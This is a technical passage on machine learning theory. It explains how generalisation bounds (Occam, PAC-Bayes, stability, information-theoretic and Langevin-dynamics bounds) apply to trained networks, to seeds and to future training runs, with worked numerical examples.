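Let ℓ_t be the actual length of message t, and let m_t be its expected length given everything that has happened in the run so far. Write L for the sum of the ℓ_t and M for the sum of the m_t. Each difference ℓ_t − m_t averages zero whatever came before, so the differences at separate steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

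E[(L − M)²] = Σ E[Var(ℓ_t | history)]

The right-hand side typically grows in proportion to the number of steps T, so the typical difference between L and M grows like √T, while M grows like T. For a network with 100 million weights, Qiu and colleagues estimate that with 99% probability L exceeds M by less than 1% by the end of training. The proof assumes an ideal encoder that can examine an unlimited number of candidates.

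This probability is over the random numbers used in coding and the batches they lead to. M is also random, because it depends on the path the teacher and student took. Suppose one seed gives M = 100 million bits and another gives 130 million. The result implies that the first network's actual code is close to 100 million bits and the second's is close to 130 million, but it does not limit the difference between the two. Qiu and colleagues state that such a limit would require a separate result about the stability of training, which they do not attempt.

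### Adding 64 bits to cover every seed

The theorem, unlike the code length, extends easily to other seeds. Let s be a seed that fixes the student's initial weights and the lists of candidates, and let m be the string of messages. Together they determine a network w(s, m). For any one seed, the possible message strings are prefix-free, so their Kraft sum is at most 1. Now put the seed itself, written in 64 bits, in front of the messages. There are 2^64 seeds, and each one's Kraft sum is now multiplied by 2^(−64), so the total is still at most 1:

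Σ_s Σ_m 2^(−(64 + L(m))) ≤ 2^64 · 2^(−64) = 1

The Occam bound therefore holds with L(m) + 64 as the code length for all 2^64 seeds at once, including those nobody has tried. In the earlier example, with a 100,000-bit description and 1.2 million training examples, the extra 64 bits widen the gap by 0.005 percentage points. For a language model trained on 2 billion tokens, they add less than a millionth of a nat to the per-token bound.

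The seed in the code need not fix everything that varies between runs. The order of the teacher's training data, and even rounding noise on the teacher's hardware, can affect the student only through the choice of candidates, which the messages already record. The developer could also include the settings in the code. As Blier and Ollivier remark, sending a few numbers adds little to its length, and 1,000 extra bits would cover 2^1,000 combinations of settings.

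A developer who picks one seed before seeing the data could leave its 64 bits out of the description. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses this argument for AI agents that develop training recipes. It treats any randomness independent of the evaluation data as fixed, proves the bound, and then averages over the randomness. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* similarly does not count a "helper string", such as the random initial weights, toward the description length if the string is fixed before seeing the data.

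The 64 bits matter for claims about many runs, though. Without them, the bound for each seed can fail on up to 5% of possible training sets, and those training sets may differ from seed to seed. On the developer's training set, the bound could then hold for most seeds and fail for others. Including the seed in the code confines all the failures to the same 5% of training sets.

How the training loss and the code length vary over seeds is still unknown. Variation in code length can matter. For a language model with 100 million weights, 2 billion training tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, one seed's code might have 100 million bits and another's 120 million. The sum of the terms C ln V and √(2C) would then be about 0.10 nats larger for the second seed. Quantised codes avoid this variation because their length is known before training, but they are longer.

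A developer could get some of both advantages by setting a limit on the code length in advance and stopping each run when it reaches the limit. The description would need a few more bits to record when training stopped. The complexity term in the Occam bound would then have the same maximum for every seed, unless the actual messages were longer than estimated, which is unlikely. Only the training loss would still vary. Some runs might stop too early to be useful, and nobody appears to have tested how many would.

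Computing one requential code length takes about 2.33 times as much compute as ordinary training, so measuring the variation across a hundred seeds would take about as much compute as 233 ordinary runs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that requential coding typically took 2 to 10 times as long as prequential coding, which needs only ordinary training, because it has to keep sampling from the teacher. Requential coding also cannot be applied to a finished network without training a new student.

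### Decoding needs reproducible arithmetic

The decoder has to recompute the student exactly at every step. If a sum rounds differently on its hardware, the student's probabilities change slightly, and candidate number 5,000 may become a different piece of text. Training on the wrong text would then make the decoder's copy differ even more from the original. Summers and Dinneen's experiments suggest that even a single rounding difference would eventually give a different network.

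This also affects the theorem, which assumes that a seed and a message string determine one network. If the order of additions varies but does not depend on the training data, a developer can treat it as fixed and obtain a bound for that order, as Bertran and colleagues do with seeds. But a whole training run has far too many possible orders to cover with 64 bits. The training sets on which the bound fails could then differ between executions, even with the same seed.

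Deterministic software settings are only a partial solution. The training framework PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that its guarantee is limited to one release on one platform. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from reproducibility across different hardware. Even the same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Their software performs additions in the same order on all hardware and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. Requential coding requires the same kind of generator, so that the decoder can produce the 5,000th candidate without first producing the previous 4,999.

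Donaghy and colleagues used this software to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights, and anyone can recompute any single training step bit for bit on several kinds of hardware. The fixed order makes some operations slower, but exact arithmetic may be getting faster. *CertiSum* (2026) describes a method for low-precision training that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, even when the work is divided among them differently. The method is often faster than training in a standard 16-bit format.

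## What does PAC-Bayes promise about the average run and the next run?

The Occam bound limits the error of a single network using the length of its description, while a PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error over a distribution of networks. Every training procedure produces such a distribution because different seeds give different networks, so a PAC-Bayes bound could cover runs that nobody has carried out.

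### The bound and its proof

PAC-Bayes uses two distributions over networks, a prior π chosen before anyone sees the training data and a posterior Q, which can be any distribution chosen afterwards. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) points out that training need not use the prior, and Q need not follow from it by Bayes' rule.

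Write R(Q) for the average risk of networks drawn from Q, and R̂(Q, S) for their average training loss. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, give the standard form of the bound, which goes back to Seeger and Maurer. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, every posterior Q satisfies

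kl(R̂(Q, S) ‖ R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ π) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

KL(Q ‖ π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the discussion of requential coding, now measured in nats. It is the average of ln(Q(w)/π(w)) over networks w drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals π, and large if Q concentrates on networks that have little probability under π.

The small kl on the left is the same divergence for two biased coins that land heads with probabilities q and p:

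kl(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

To get a limit on the risk, a computer searches for the largest p that satisfies the inequality. A simpler but looser version uses Pinsker's inequality, 2(p − q)² ≤ kl(q ‖ p), which gives

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q, S) + √([KL(Q ‖ π) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n))

The two versions differ most when the training error is low. If it is zero and the right-hand side of the kl bound is c, the risk is at most 1 − e^(−c), which is roughly c when c is small. The square-root version gives √(c/2).

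The proof starts by comparing Q with π. For any function φ of a network and the training data, Jensen's inequality gives

E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q ‖ π) + ln E_π[e^φ]

where the subscripts show which distribution the network comes from. Now set φ(w, S) = n · kl(R̂(w, S) ‖ R(w)). The last term no longer involves Q, so a limit on it works for all posteriors at once. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, E_π[e^φ] is at most 1/δ times its average over all possible training sets.

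Because π does not depend on the data, we can calculate that average by fixing a network and then averaging over training sets. The training loss of a fixed network is an average of n independent numbers, and Maurer showed that the average of e^φ is then at most 2√n. Since kl is convex, kl of the average losses is at most the average of kl over networks. Dividing by n gives the bound.

The Occam bound is essentially the special case in which Q puts all its probability on one network. With the prior π(w) = 2^(−L(w)), where L(w) is the code length, the divergence is ln(1/π(w)) = L(w) ln 2, and the square-root version becomes the Occam bound with ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). For 1.2 million examples, this adds the equivalent of 11 bits to the description. The kl version more than makes up for this at low error. In the earlier example, a 100,000-bit description added 17.0 percentage points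 to the training error, whereas the kl version limits the network's risk to 5.6% if it makes no training errors.

### The average run

If the training set is fixed and the seed varies, the trained network is a random draw from some distribution Q_S, and the theorem applies to Q_S as it does to any other posterior. It bounds the average error over all training runs on that data, including future ones.

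Suppose the bound shows that the average run has an error of at most 2%. By Markov's inequality, at most a fifth of runs can have an error of 10% or more, so the next run from a random seed has at most a 20% chance of doing so. The average alone can't guarantee anything stronger, because it would be exactly 2% if a fifth of runs had 10% error and the rest had none. PAC-Bayes theory usually treats the posterior as a system that draws a new network for every prediction. The average is that system's long-run error rate, but a developer who trains and deploys one network gets a single draw, whose error may be higher.

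To evaluate the bound for ordinary training, a developer would also need KL(Q_S ‖ π), which depends on how probable each trained network is. Running the procedure yields samples from Q_S without revealing their probabilities. We can still see roughly how large the divergence must be. With the code-based prior,

KL(Q_S ‖ π) = (average of L(W) over runs) · ln 2 − H(Q_S)

where H(Q_S) is the entropy of the distribution of trained networks. If all the randomness comes from a 64-bit seed, there are at most 2^64 possible networks and the entropy is at most 64 bits. The divergence is therefore the average code length minus at most 64 bits, which is hardly an improvement on the Occam bound. For a much smaller divergence, the posterior has to be spread over far more networks. Theorists achieve this by adding noise to the trained weights, or by modelling the initial weights as draws from a continuous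 distribution.

### A noisy network built for the bound

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, added noise to the weights of trained networks. They first trained the networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples. They then replaced each weight with a normal distribution, initially centred on its trained value, and used gradient descent again to adjust the centres and widths to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. Wider distributions reduce the divergence from the prior, but too much noise increases the training error.

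The network with the lowest bound had one layer of 600 hidden units and 471,000 weights. Its noisy version misclassified about 3.4% of test images. The divergence was 5,144 nats, and the bound on the error was 16.1%. A network with 2.4 million weights had a bound of 22.3%. These bounds are loose, but they were among the first to rule out any error rate for networks with many more weights than training examples. Training on random labels raised the divergence to 201,131 nats and made the bound vacuous.

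The bound averages over the noise around one trained network, so it does not cover the distribution of runs. It does not cover the original network either, because a limit on the average error does not limit the error at one chosen point. This is true even though Dziugaite and Roy found that the original weights were closer to the centre of the noise than a typical draw, and so would not be unusual as a draw.

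The prior is also specific to one run, because Dziugaite and Roy centred it on that run's random initial weights. They did so partly because reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. Two runs could therefore learn the same function but end with very different weights, and the prior is defined over weights. A layer of 600 units has 600! orderings, so accounting for them could reduce the divergence by up to ln(600!) ≈ 3,242 nats if the prior is the same for every ordering. Dziugaite and Roy considered that calculation intractable. Random initial weights already make some orderings more likely than others, and if training mostly preserves this, a prior centred on them avoids much of the problem.

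A different seed gives the prior a different centre. A developer can cover all 64-bit seeds at the same confidence level by averaging their priors, which adds at most 44 nats to the divergence, or less than 1% in this case. The theorem then applies to every seed, but the developer still has to optimise and evaluate the noisy network for each one. Dziugaite and Roy left open whether SGD necessarily finds solutions surrounded by a region of low error, which their method needs.

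### Stability under changes to the data

Algorithmic stability avoids the distribution of trained weights altogether. It measures how much the result of training depends on any one example. Let A(S, θ) be the network that a procedure produces from data S and random choices θ, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The procedure is β-uniformly stable if, for all training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and every test example z,

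|E_θ[ℓ(A(S, θ), z) − ℓ(A(S′, θ), z)]| ≤ β

Uniform stability averages the loss over θ before making the comparison. Two individual runs may therefore produce quite different networks when one example changes, as long as the average loss over seeds stays almost the same. The sensitivity to tiny changes that Summers and Dinneen measured is compatible with uniform stability.

If a procedure is β-uniformly stable, its expected generalisation gap is at most β. If we replace one training example zᵢ with a fresh one and retrain, the new network has never seen zᵢ, so its expected loss on zᵢ equals the expected risk. The old network was trained on zᵢ, and its expected loss on zᵢ, averaged over i, is the expected training loss. Stability limits the difference between these two expected losses to β.

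Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, calculated β for SGD with one example per step. They imagined two runs with the same random choices, on datasets that differ in one example. At each step, SGD picks the differing example with probability 1/n. If no gradient is longer than L, such a step of size α_t moves the two sets of weights apart by at most 2α_t L. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, and the steps are not too large, the other steps never increase the distance. Adding everything up gives

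β ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + … + α_T)

so shorter training gives a smaller gap. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least at some fixed rate, the steps on shared examples pull the two runs together. A suitable constant step size then gives a limit that does not grow with the number of steps.

The losses of neural networks are not convex, and ordinary steps can drive the two runs apart. Hardt and colleagues could still limit β if the step size at step t is at most c/t. Let s be the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Then, apart from constant factors,

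β ≲ T^(sc/(sc+1)) / n

For a million examples and a million steps, this is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ if sc = 0.1, but 10⁻³ if sc = 1. The step sizes have to shrink quickly, and the proof requires the smoothness condition to hold for all possible weights.

Uniform stability is also too strict for networks that can memorise, because it has to hold for every training set, including those with random labels. Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network, trained for 120 passes on random labels, had 0.7% training error and 50.8% test error. Since β is at least the expected gap, uniform stability for that procedure requires a β of about 0.5, even if the developer uses only correct labels.

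The result of Hardt and colleagues concerns the expected gap over both data and seeds, while later work bounds the gap with high probability over the data. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, improved the older bound of order (β + 1/n)√(n ln(1/δ)) to one of order √((β + 1/n) ln(1/δ)). With a million examples, β = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the old bound is 173 percentage points and the new one is 5.5, ignoring constant factors. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, sharpened the bounds further and showed that their central estimate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. For a randomised procedure, one can apply these results to the loss averaged over seeds, which again gives a guarantee for the average run.

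### The cost of choosing a seed

London (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, combined stability with PAC-Bayes by placing the prior and posterior on the random choices θ instead of the weights. Ordinary training draws θ independently of the data, so the posterior equals the prior and their divergence is zero, even if the distribution of trained weights is unknown. The divergence becomes positive only if the data influence the random choices, for instance when a developer trains from several seeds and keeps the best network.

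London's first theorem uses pointwise hypothesis stability. Replace a training example zᵢ by a fresh one, retrain with the same θ, and record the absolute change in the loss on zᵢ. The procedure is stable in this sense if the average change is at most β, where the average is over datasets and random choices. Because this is an average over the actual data distribution, random labels do not affect it when the real labels are meaningful. If the loss is at most M, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, every posterior Q satisfies

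gap(Q) ≤ √( (χ²(Q ‖ π) + 1)/δ · (2M²/n + 12Mβ) )

where gap(Q) is the average generalisation gap over random choices drawn from Q, and χ²(Q ‖ π) + 1 is the average of (Q(θ)/π(θ))² over θ drawn from π.

For example, suppose a developer lists 151 seeds in advance, with equal prior probabilities, and let M = 1, n = 10⁶, δ = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶. If the developer picks a seed at random, the posterior equals the prior and χ² is zero. The average gap over the 151 seeds is at most √(20 × 0.000014), or 1.7 points. If the developer instead uses the data to pick the best seed, the posterior puts all its probability on that seed. The ratio Q/π is 151 there and zero elsewhere, so χ² + 1 = 151²/151 = 151. The limit on the gap increases by a factor of √151 ≈ 12.3, to 20.6 points.

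This is a high price compared with the Occam bound, where specifying one of 151 seeds takes 8 bits. The χ² divergence grows in proportion to the number of seeds, while a KL divergence grows only with its logarithm. London also proved a KL version:

gap(Q) ≤ β + √( 2(KL(Q ‖ π) + ln(2/δ)) · ((M + 2nβ)²/n + 4Tβ_θ²) )

With T = 10⁶ training steps and β_θ = 10⁻⁶, the limit is 1.0 point for blind random choices. Keeping the best of 151 independent draws makes any particular θ at most 151 times as probable, so the divergence is at most ln 151 ≈ 5 nats and the limit rises only to 1.5 points.

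The KL version, however, requires both uniform stability and that changing a single random choice, such as which example SGD uses at one step, changes the loss on any test example by at most β_θ. London proved this second condition only for strongly convex losses. It is unlikely to hold with a β_θ small enough to be useful for ordinary networks, because Summers and Dinneen, as well as Kwok and colleagues, found that even changing one weight early in training can lead to a different solution.

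No one has established a β as small as 10⁻⁶ for deep networks, and in most cases a β that small is impossible. Under pointwise stability, β is also at least as large as the expected gap, so β = 10⁻⁶ would require an expected gap of at most 0.0001 points. At δ = 0.05, the χ² version becomes vacuous once β exceeds 0.42 points. Trained on correct labels, Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network had 0.1% training error and 1.8% test error before they added noise. If that 1.7-point gap is typical of the procedure, London's limit is over 200 points even for a blind choice. The calculation with 151 seeds therefore shows how much selection raises the limit, but it cannot be used to certify such a network.

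London also tested a version of SGD that picks difficult examples more often, so the posterior depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, averaged over ten seeds, it reduced training error faster than uniform sampling. A stronger preference for difficult examples reduced it even faster but lowered test accuracy, as one would expect if the random choices had overfitted the data.

### Bounds on a single draw

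A developer who deploys one network would prefer a bound on that network to one on the average. Single-draw bounds provide this. Rivasplata and colleagues proved a general theorem which, for losses between 0 and 1, implies that

kl(R̂(W, S) ‖ R(W)) ≤ [ln(Q_S(W)/π(W)) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of both the data S and the network W from Q_S. The proof is nearly the same as before, except that Markov's inequality now applies to the data and the network together. The KL divergence, an average over networks, gives way to the log ratio for the network actually drawn.

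Bastian and colleagues motivate such bounds with medical diagnosis, where a patient should not get a different answer each time the system draws a new classifier. With a posterior like Dziugaite and Roy's, a developer could add the noise once, keep the resulting network and certify it.

The joint probability also limits the fraction of runs that violate their bounds. Take δ = 0.001. If, on more than 5% of training sets, more than 2% of runs violated their bounds, the total failure probability would exceed 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. So with 95% confidence over the data, at most 2% of runs on that data violate their bounds. Going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.001 adds only 3.9 nats to the numerator. Applying Markov's inequality to the average error gives a much weaker guarantee, since an average error of 2% still allows 4% of runs to have 50% error.

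Each run still has its own bound, though, because the log ratio and the training error depend on the draw. At least 98% of runs satisfy their own bounds, but some of those bounds may be high. The theorem also covers only networks drawn from Q_S. If the developer draws 151 networks and keeps the best, dividing δ by 151 restores the guarantee and adds 5 nats.

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) removed the log ratio's dependence on the draw. One case of their theorem gives

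kl(R̂(W, S) ‖ R(W)) ≤ [D₂(Q_S ‖ π) + ln(16√n/δ³)] / n

where D₂, a Rényi divergence, is the logarithm of the average of Q_S(W)/π(W) over runs. It is at least as large as the KL divergence, but it is the same for every run on a given training set. Only the training error then varies between runs. The stricter confidence term adds about 0.002 to the right-hand side for 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Viallard and colleagues found their version easier to optimise because the log ratio can vary a lot from draw to draw. Both versions still require knowledge of Q_S, which ordinary training does not supply.

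### Following the density through training

*Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Farghly and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate the log ratio for ordinary gradient descent. The prior is the distribution ρ₀ of the initial weights, and the posterior is the distribution ρ_T of the weights after training for time T. Training is deterministic once the data and initial weights are fixed, so one can follow how it changes the probability density along a run's path.

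The formula is simplest for gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. The weights w_t move at each moment in the direction that reduces the training objective C fastest. The log ratio is then

ln(ρ_T(w_T)/ρ₀(w_T)) = ln(ρ₀(w₀)/ρ₀(w_T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ΔC(w_t) dt

Putting this into the single-draw bound gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the initial weights, with no noise added to the trained network.

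The first term on the right compares how probable the starting and final weights are under the initial distribution. If the initial weights are normal with mean zero and variance σ², it equals (‖w_T‖² − ‖w₀‖²)/(2σ²), so the bound gets worse as the weights grow.

The second term adds up the Laplacian ΔC, the sum of the second derivatives of C with respect to each weight. Where the Laplacian is positive, paths from nearby starting points converge on balance, and the density rises. For a single weight with C(w) = kw²/2, gradient flow gives w_t = w₀e^(−kt), so after time T the paths are closer together than their starting points were by a factor of e^(kT). The density has risen by the same factor, and the Laplacian term is kT.

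In this example, the term keeps growing even after the weight has practically stopped moving. The same happens to the general bound, because long training concentrates the probability on the local minima of the objective. A continuous prior gives zero probability to any single point, so the divergence becomes infinite. The bound would therefore be vacuous for training that always ended at the same network, even a good one. The prior describes untrained networks, and any strong agreement among trained ones counts as dependence on the data.

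The bound can be large well before that point because the Laplacian adds up contributions from all the weights. Suppose a million weights each contribute 0.1 nats, and there are 50,000 training examples. The total is 100,000 nats, or 2 per example, and the limit on the risk is 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86% even with no training errors. Clerico and colleagues give reasons why real networks might do better. Studies of trained networks suggest that late in training the objective curves strongly in only a few directions. In a simple model that trains only the last layer on random features, the Laplacian stays bounded as the number of features grows. For very wide networks trained with small steps, the first term grows in proportion to layer width, while the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

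For gradient descent with discrete steps, a sum over steps replaces the integral. The steps must be small relative to the curvature, so that no step takes two different sets of weights to the same point. Another version covers SGD, and its probability is also over the choice of batches. All versions treat the initial weights as truly random, although a real seed selects one of a finite number of starting points.

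The developer also has to fix the training time in advance. Choosing the best of K times fixed beforehand adds only ln K to the numerator, but stopping when the results look good invalidates the bound. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for training with random noise at every step. It bounds the largest generalisation gap at any point during a run, so the guarantee holds whenever the developer stops. The bound averages this largest gap over the noise, so it again applies to the average run.

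Clerico and colleagues left it to future experiments to test how tight their bounds are. A developer can calculate the bound for a completed run from the curvature along its path. Predicting the next run's bound would also require knowing how much the final weights, the accumulated curvature and the training error vary between seeds.

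## Can a procedure be bounded before any network has been trained?

Most bounds on trained networks depend on something measured in a finished run, such as a code length or the curvature along the path of training. A bound calculated before training would cover future runs without anyone having to examine them. An experiment from 2016 shows why the architecture, the optimiser and the settings are rarely enough to calculate one.

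### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of the image classifier Inception on CIFAR-10, once with the real labels and once with random ones. With the same settings, both networks reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy was 85.75% with the real labels and 9.78% with the random ones, which is no better than guessing. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels in 1,000 classes.

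Random labels are a possible data source, and the generalisation gap on them was 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the architecture, optimiser, settings and number of examples has the same value whatever the data source, so it must be at least 90 points. A useful bound must also depend on the data distribution or the trained network. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains the conflict with classical theory. If training could reach only a simple set of networks, it would fail to fit random labels, and the high training error would be a warning.

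This argument applies only to procedures that can memorise. Zhang and colleagues found one exception. The classifier AlexNet did not converge on random labels when they added weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

### How much a network reveals about its training data

One way to bring in the data distribution is to ask how much the trained network reveals about its training set. Let Q_S be the distribution of networks that different seeds produce from the training set S, and let Q̄ be the distribution when the training set varies as well. The mutual information I(S; W) is the average of KL(Q_S ‖ Q̄) over training sets. It is zero if training ignores the data. For losses between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

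|E[R(W) − R̂(W, S)]| ≤ √(I(S; W) / (2n))

with the information in nats. The proof compares the real pair (S, W) with a pair in which the network comes from a different, independent training set. In the second pair the average gap is zero, because the network has never seen S. The inequality that starts the PAC-Bayes proof, combined with the one behind Hoeffding's bound, then gives for every λ > 0

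λ · E[R(W) − R̂(W, S)] ≤ I(S; W) + λ²/(8n)

Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(8n · I(S; W)) gives the result, and the same argument works for negative gaps.

The average is over both training sets and seeds, so the next run means a new sample and a new seed. With 50,000 examples, a limit of 5 points on the average gap requires the network to contain at most 250 nats, or about 360 bits, of information about its training set. Positive and negative gaps could cancel in that average, but Xu and Raginsky also bound the average absolute gap, again at about 5 points. By Markov's inequality, at most a tenth of runs then have a gap of 50 points or more. Another of their theorems lowers the 50 points to about 32, which is still a weak guarantee for the next run.

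The bound is useless for random labels, as it should be. A network that reproduces n random labels in ten classes contains at least n ln 10 nats of information about its training set, so the bound is at least √(ln 10 / 2), or 107 points, which is above the 100-point maximum.

Nobody knows I(S; W) for ordinary training, because it depends on the unknown data distribution and on the networks that other training sets would have produced. Averaging over seeds does little to reduce it, since a 64-bit seed can lower it by at most 64 bits. A developer can limit I(S; W) to at most ln k nats by restricting training to k possible networks. The 10,000-bit codes of Lotfi and colleagues set such a limit before training starts.

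Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe several refinements. One uses the information the network reveals about each example, and another is based on whether an observer could identify the training examples from the network. They also give a case where most information-based bounds fail but uniform stability succeeds.

### Random networks that fit the data

Much stronger guarantees are possible for an idealised procedure that picks random weights repeatedly until the network classifies every training example correctly. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that most networks found this way generalise well if a much smaller network could do the task.

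They consider tasks with two classes. Each weight takes one of q values, including zero, with equal probability. They assume that there is a "teacher", a network with the same number of layers but fewer neurons, that labels every input correctly. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the same function as the teacher. If p is below 1/2 and δ below 1/5, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data and the network,

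R(W) ≤ [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / n

The reason is that the random networks can be drawn before anyone looks at the data. After about 1/p draws, one of them will match the teacher. That network fits any training set, so the search stops there at the latest. The procedure therefore chooses from a list of about 1/p networks that does not depend on the data. A network with risk above ε fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that some such network on the list fits the data is at most e^(−εn)/p. Setting this equal to δ gives ε = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)]/n. The term in the theorem is somewhat larger because the match to the teacher may take more than about 1/p draws to appear.

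A wide network can copy a narrow teacher in a great many ways, which keeps p from being extremely small. Some of its neurons have to match the teacher's, and the rest must have no effect. If each neuron has its own scaling factor, setting two numbers to zero disables it, whatever its other weights are. Write d_l for the number of neurons in layer l of the wide network and d\*_l for the number in the teacher, with layer 0 standing for the inputs. Then

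ln(1/p) ≤ ln q · Σ (d\*_l d\*_{l−1} + 2d_l)

For example, suppose a network has 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons, one output and 16 possible values per weight, and that a teacher with 10 hidden neurons exists. The sum is 9,852, so ln(1/p) is at most 27,316. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the risk is at most 2.7%. Doubling the width of the large network raises this bound only to 3.3%. If the bound were instead based on all 787,002 of the network's adjustable numbers, it would be 218%.

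Buzaglo and colleagues also derive a run-level claim. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, less than a fraction δ of the networks that fit the data have a risk of ε or more, where

δ = 2 exp(−[εn − ln(1/p)] / 6)

In the example, with ε = 3%, δ is below 10⁻¹⁹³. Nobody has to train a network to obtain this figure.

The bound is useful only if a small teacher exists, and for real tasks nobody knows whether one does. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that for the standard classifier ResNet18 on ImageNet, a teacher one eighth as wide, with about 241,000 weights, would make the bound match an error rate of 30%. They cannot check whether such a teacher exists, because training a network that narrow directly might not find it. For random labels there is almost certainly no small teacher, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues. If the teacher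 makes some mistakes, a weaker version of the theorem holds, in which the number of examples needed grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Does SGD behave like random sampling?

Developers train networks with SGD or one of its variants, not by guessing. Buzaglo and colleagues say guessing is infeasible with more than a few dozen training examples. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares the functions that SGD finds with those of random networks that fit the same data, to see how much they differ.

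In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They started each network from different random weights, stopped training it as soon as it made no training errors, and recorded how it labelled 100 test images. They could not sample random networks directly, so they drew a million labellings from a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact as networks become infinitely wide.

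The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random sampler. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. For the common labellings, the two frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between the two frequencies with other optimisers, and on film reviews and pictures of clothing.

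This is good evidence that theorems about random networks are informative about typical SGD runs, at least on small two-class tasks. It is much weaker evidence about rare runs. In 2.3% of cases, SGD produced a labelling that never appeared among the million random draws. Some of these labellings may be too rare to appear in both samples, but a rare bad run would also fall into this group.

The guarantee could carry over to SGD even if SGD matched random sampling only loosely. If SGD produced no function more than K times as often as the random sampler, a fraction δ of bad random networks would imply at most a fraction Kδ of bad SGD runs. With δ = 10⁻¹⁹³, K could be as large as 10¹⁹⁰ and at most one SGD run in a thousand would be bad. But the limit of K must also hold for the bad functions, which the random sampler produces too rarely for a million draws to include any, so only a theorem about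 SGD could establish it.

### Training with constant noise

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, proved a bound for an idealised version of gradient descent that adds random noise throughout training. The weights change according to

dw = −∇L(w) dt − (λ/β) w dt + √(2/β) dB

where L is the loss that training tries to reduce, measured on the training data. The first term moves the weights downhill, the second pulls them weakly towards zero, and B is Brownian motion, which supplies the noise. Physicists call 1/β the temperature, so a smaller β means more noise. The initial weights come from a normal distribution with variance 1/λ, which matches the pull towards zero. Let L₀ be the average of L over these untrained networks. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the average gap over runs is at most

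√([βL₀ + ln(1/δ)] / (2n))

at any training time chosen in advance. The formula contains neither the number of weights nor the length of training, and a developer can evaluate it before the first step. Some earlier bounds for this kind of training grew exponentially with β, and others required measurements of the gradients during the run.

The proof uses a version of the second law of thermodynamics. Let ρ₀ be the distribution of the initial weights and ρ_t their distribution at time t. The noisy process has a stationary distribution ρ∞, which it leaves unchanged, and the density of ρ∞ is proportional to ρ₀(w)e^(−βL(w)). According to the second law in this form, KL(ρ_t ‖ ρ∞) never increases. Writing out this divergence at the start and at time t, and cancelling the constant that appears in both, gives

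KL(ρ_t ‖ ρ₀) ≤ β · (L₀ − L_t)

where L_t is the average of L at time t. The distribution can therefore move away from its starting point only as far as the fall in the loss allows, and since the loss is never negative, the divergence is at most βL₀. A PAC-Bayes bound with ρ₀ as the prior does the rest. Without noise, as in the bound of Clerico and colleagues, the divergence can grow without limit.

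Harel and colleagues tested the method on sorting handwritten digits into two classes, using small steps to approximate the continuous process. The bounds on the gap hold with 99% confidence.

| β | Training error | Test error | Limit on the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03n | 10.7% | 11.6% | 10.5 points |
| 0.15n | 5.0% | 4.9% | 23.4 points |
| 0.4n | 2.8% | 3.6% | 38.1 points |
| n | 1.6% | 2.8% | 60.3 points |
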